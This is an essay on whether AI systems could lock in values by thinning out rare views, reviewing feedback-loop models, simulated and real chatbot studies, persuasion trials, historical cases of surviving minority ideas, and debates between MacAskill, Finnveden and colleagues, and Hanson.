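A value or belief is locked in if even a good case for an alternative would not change it. Widespread agreement is not enough. Almost everybody accepts that the Earth goes round the Sun, but people would still consider strong contrary evidence. Similarly, if all the builders in a district use one lime recipe but would switch after seeing a better wall, the recipe is popular but not locked in. Lock-in can also exist without agreement, since most people under a stable dictatorship could privately reject the official values and be unable to change them. Most studies of AI and diversity measure how alike answers or texts are,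 so they can detect uniformity but not lock-in.

### From a rare view to a fixed one

Suppose a small religious community believes that lenders should cancel unpaid debts every seven years, and a few dozen pamphlets set out its reasons. Thinner knowledge could lead to lock-in like this:

1. AI answers about debt, and the pages people write with AI, mostly leave the idea out.
2. People who ask about debt stop coming across it.
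3. Someone who finds the lending laws unjust has no worked-out alternative to propose, so the laws face weaker criticism.
4. New writing takes the laws for granted and trains the next models, which mention alternatives even less.
5. Eventually people dismiss the idea even when somebody explains it well.

Without the last step, the result is a forgotten idea that one persuasive preacher could bring back.

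There is good evidence that AI systems leave out uncommon views. In tests by Peter and colleagues, for example, finished models rarely proposed alternative economic systems. Reasons can also disappear when one AI system passes text to another. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a short news article about a library renovation through 100 AI relays, each instructed to share the important parts. On average, about nine of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 relays.

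Names and places survived best as texts were relayed. Percentages, quotations, reservations and claims, such as a councillor's objection that the timetable was unrealistic, faded quickly. Readers could therefore learn who opposed a plan without learning why. When several political arguments appeared in one text, weaker but valid ones disappeared while the strong ones survived. People rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model, and the instruction to share the important parts may have led it to drop the rest.

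It is less certain that people stop encountering uncommon views. They also hear about debt from relatives, clergy and teachers, and studies of AI answers don't measure those conversations. The gap could widen if a new generation assumed that the knowledge it inherited was complete, as in Peterson's simulation. But nobody has measured whether critics of existing laws now find less material. Experiments, mostly on small models given little fresh data, show that one model's omissions can carry over into the next.

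### Trust and double-counted evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why people might dismiss a good argument when they finally hear one. In its model, one AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same quantity, such as how many years a lime wall lasts. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement with some random error. The people also consult the AI, and the AI learns from what they report. The people don't talk to each other.

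Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's answer. A weight of 0.1 means taking a belief with a tenth of the confidence its holder reports. Confidence then changes from round to round as follows:

person's new confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's last confidence

AI's new confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × sum of people's last confidence

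People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already contains their own opinions. Suppose a builder tells the AI that lime walls last 40 years. The AI combines this with similar reports and answers "about 40 years". The builder takes the answer as confirmation and repeats the figure with more confidence, which makes the AI's next answer more confident too, without anyone having looked at another wall.

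If everybody's confidence rises by one unit, each person gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units through the AI. When that product is below 1, every echo is weaker than the last. At 0.5, for example, the echoes add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds one extra unit. When the product is above 1, the echoes grow. The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that estimates converge on the truth up to this threshold and have zero probability of doing so above it. With 101 participants, weights of 0.1 in each direction put the product exactly at the threshold (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), so lock-in needs weights only slightly higher than that. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. Confidence from the first measurements is then 1,024 times as strong after five trips through the AI, while new measurements arrive at the same slow rate as before, so later evidence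 hardly affects the estimates.

The proof shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value, not that it will be badly wrong. If 100 people take independent measurements in the first rounds, most of their errors cancel out. With both weights at 0.2, the group would typically miss the truth by roughly a tenth of the usual error in one measurement. The miss would be larger if the first 100 people had all relied on the same faulty manual. The group would then stay close to the manual's figure even after later measurements contradicted it.

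Having many users does not automatically push a system over the threshold either. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each individual less weight as a group grows. If an AI system gave all its users together the weight of one participant, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Nobody has measured these weights for a real system.

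If double counting is the cause, recording where a claim came from should help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models from two families to discount reports that only repeat earlier ones. In each of three simulated rounds, the model received one more AI report and up to three human repetitions, none of which added new evidence. The training cut drift and error by 65 to 91 per cent on average. However, the study used a formula to simulate the people, and real people may not discount a claim they have heard four times.

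How much people trust AI may depend on whether they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who received feedback after each conversation came to rely on some assistants more than others. In a second experiment without feedback, reliance showed no systematic change. A builder who follows poor advice gets feedback when the wall cracks, but someone who asks an AI system whether lenders should cancel debts may never get any. Poor advice about values could therefore influence people for longer than poor advice about building.

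### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with written opinions. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted over 200 rounds. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent back a combined statement. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, and their instructions set how much they should trust it. The topics came from Reddit's debate forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations.

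Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and the group finished at about 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs. Some simulated people reversed their view completely, while others hedged it.

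Simple averaging would have left the group near 0.5, so something else moved it. Qiu and colleagues note that language models favour popular beliefs. GPT-4.1 Nano may also have had its own biases, which could have entered every round because it played both the authority and all 100 people. Running the simulation with several models, and again with an authority that passed on nothing, would help separate these causes. Real people also encounter new evidence and argue with each other. Qiu and colleagues list simulations with new evidence as future work.

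### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and selected the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

To measure variety, they arranged all the concepts in a tree, with narrow subjects on small branches and broad ones on large branches. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" might share a small branch about medical ethics, while "abortion" and "import duties" might meet only near the trunk. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, then

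variety = 1 − ln(average of *T*/*B*) / ln *T*

The score is close to 1 if random pairs are unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held a thousand concepts.

Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts in people's messages fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. Other measures gave conflicting trends for GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all subjects, variety fell for both models.

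They also tested whether the trend changed when newer versions of OpenAI's models replaced older ones on the site. If people's ideas influence a model's training and the model then influences people, an update could speed up the loss of variety. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, shouldn't change the trend on the day of an update. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. For the later GPT-3.5 update, the result was weak or absent on several other measures.

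A further test followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance. If updates had no effect, there would be a 7 per cent chance of a result at least that strong.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and write that they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at about the same time as an update, and three updates are too few to rule out coincidence. People may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. Above all, the test measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so it wouldn't detect a change of mind in someone who asks only about abortion.

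The closest thing to a replication, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), followed WildChat users over time and counted how many kinds of task and subject each person brought to the models. The number rose for people with low or moderate activity and did not change significantly for the most active. Among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, it fell by about 10 to 30 per cent. The study did not single out values or test the effect of updates, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main finding, but it does suggest that patterns from one chatbot may not hold for another.

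### What people write and believe after using AI

Qiu and colleagues called for randomised trials with people. Several later trials tested parts of the feedback loop, but none of those described below retrained an AI model on what its users wrote afterwards.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some worked alone, some had feedback from one AI assistant, and others had feedback from both Claude and ChatGPT, each in a different role. The average similarity of ideas between writers was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant therefore made ideas slightly more alike, at least in a session of a few minutes. AI help also improved the essays. The difference in similarity between one assistant and two could be due to chance. If it is real,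 the study can't show whether it came from the second model or the separate roles.

AI can also change the position a text takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. But the 27 heavy users chose how much to use AI, and people without a strong opinion may be the most willing to let it write for them.

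In the second part of the study, three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert comments the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models made larger changes and all moved the essays in a similar direction. Self-selection can't explain this result. If many people have AI polish their arguments, later models could learn from a public debate that looks more uniform than people's opinions are.

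Conversations with AI can change what people believe as well as what they write. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were and then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot argued for a more lenient judgement if a rating was above the middle of the scale and a stricter one if it was below. The researchers followed up with 47 of the participants and found the lasting changes that the title describes. A chatbot with these instructions would pull a population's judgements closer together, but one with different instructions could drive them apart. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a 1,912-person experiment on how slanted accounts of historical events affect readers.

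Chatbots' power to persuade is also evidence against lock-in, because it shows that people will reconsider. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent after a balanced one and 33 per cent after one that agreed. The study had only 83 participants, so the gap between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots could be due to chance. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking to an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 percentage points, whether or not people knew they were talking to a machine.

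But a conspiracy theory is often a minority view, and an AI system that can talk people out of a false one could probably also weaken a true but unpopular belief. The effect on neglected views depends on which side the system argues, and its developer largely decides that. Developers could have a chatbot raise the best objection to whatever the user believes, or have it agree, which many users might prefer.

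### Old arguments that came back

Opposition to slavery is the clearest case of a minority view that later prevailed. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers against slavery, arguing that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. Local meetings passed the petition upward until the yearly meeting set it aside. It was then forgotten until 1844, but because an institution had kept it, someone could find it and abolitionists could use it.

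But other Quakers, such as John Woolman and Anthony Benezet, made the case against slavery in the eighteenth century, and in 1776, while the petition was still lost, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting forbade its members to own slaves. The later campaigners apparently didn't need the petition, because they belonged to a community that took the same moral principle seriously and allowed members to press an unpopular conclusion. MacAskill doubts that abolition was inevitable. If he is right, the survival of such a community may have mattered a great deal.

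Happier World's *What is value lock-in?*, a video based on MacAskill's book, describes how Confucianism began as one of many competing schools in China and became dominant after the short-lived Qin dynasty fell. The Communist government suppressed it after 1949, and it is now reviving. A philosophy can therefore lose its dominance in a country after many centuries and still survive an attempt to remove it.

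The historian Sima Qian wrote around 100 BC that a scholar called Fu Sheng hid a copy of the *Book of Documents*, a Confucian text, in a wall when the Qin government banned it. After the wars that followed, Fu Sheng found that dozens of sections were gone, and he taught from the 29 that remained.

No such teacher taught the works of the philosopher Mozi, who argued for impartial concern for everyone. His school died out in antiquity. Much of his book survived, largely because Daoist compilers included it in their own collection of scriptures, but it had few serious readers until Chinese scholars returned to it in the eighteenth century. For most of two thousand years, it had little influence on how people lived.

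These cases partly support the argument that losing rare views could lock in values. Critics use old material when they have it, and losing it would make their work harder. But people can also reach a moral conclusion without a text. Farmers who have never seen the debt pamphlets might decide after two failed harvests that lenders should cancel what they owe. People can also now ask an AI system for the best case for cancelling debts and get several arguments in seconds, including some that the pamphlets left out. They still have to think of asking, though, and invented arguments can't replace a record of what happened when a community tried cancelling debts.

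### When nothing is forgotten

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry that values could be preserved too well. In the past, even powerful institutions changed because their founders died, their successors reinterpreted the rules, and copied texts accumulated mistakes. Digital storage can nearly eliminate copying mistakes. Suppose a system keeps three copies of a document, compares them regularly and accepts the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a given bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong at the time of a check, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

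Exact words don't settle what a rule means in new circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also store digital minds, either AI systems or simulated people, and consult them whenever a question came up. Such an institution would not pass to successors, and its values would not drift. The researchers argue that it could pursue the same values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

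Such an institution would not need to destroy rare knowledge, so preserving more of the past would not protect against this form of lock-in. The institution could keep every pamphlet about cancelling debts, perfectly scanned and well indexed, and still prevent anyone from changing the law. Good records might even help it, because officials could compare each generation's opinions with the founders' and correct any departure.

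The economist Robin Hanson finds the reasoning incomplete. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change. Software can last too, yet "it consistently rots". Error correction protects a program's code, but the program may stop working properly when everything around it changes. A long life also doesn't give an institution the power to suppress its rivals. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs one AI system to gain overwhelming power very quickly, which he considers unlikely.

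They also disagree about the remedy. MacAskill accepts that societies may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. An international body with authority over how AI systems present moral questions would raise the same problem, even if it began by protecting minority views.

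MacAskill has since described several developments that could make early choices last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement and the first immortal beings, among others, though MacAskill says he isn't very confident they will occur. Most of these work through power or technology rather than forgetting. Thinner knowledge could help a global power establish itself, since fewer people would have an alternative in mind, but forgetting alone seems unlikely to lock in a society's values for thousands of years.

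### Who holds the alternatives

If both worries are reasonable, the number of independent holders of a view may matter more than the number of stored copies. A company could withdraw a thousand copies of the debt pamphlets at once, but four communities with one copy each would have to decide separately to give theirs up. Their members can also apply the idea to mortgages or object when somebody misrepresents it, which an archive can't do.

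The model by Qiu and colleagues gives another reason to favour several holders. Suppose 100 people use one AI system and the weight in each direction is 0.15. The product is 100 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25, which is above the threshold. If the same people split equally among four systems that don't learn from each other, the product for each system is 0.56, and false confidence fades. This only works if the systems are separate and don't give each user four times as much weight because they have fewer users. The small trial with two writing assistants points the same way, as does Hodel and West's finding that several models trained on divided text eventually outperformed one.

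Qiu and colleagues warn that giving everyone a personal AI system replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, which is not necessarily better. For one person and one system, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own evidence. That condition is hard to meet on a factual question, but it might be met when a lonely person asks a flattering chatbot for moral guidance. Society could then contain many views, but hardly anyone would reconsider their own.

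People who still live by a rare belief also provide evidence that no document can. If 200 people still cancel each other's debts every seven years, an outsider can visit them and find out whether anybody is willing to lend in the sixth year. A critic of the lending laws could cite the answer, and a journalist could publish it as new data for the next AI models. If the community disperses, its pamphlets may remain in an archive for centuries, but a reader who finds them will have only the community's own claim that the system worked.
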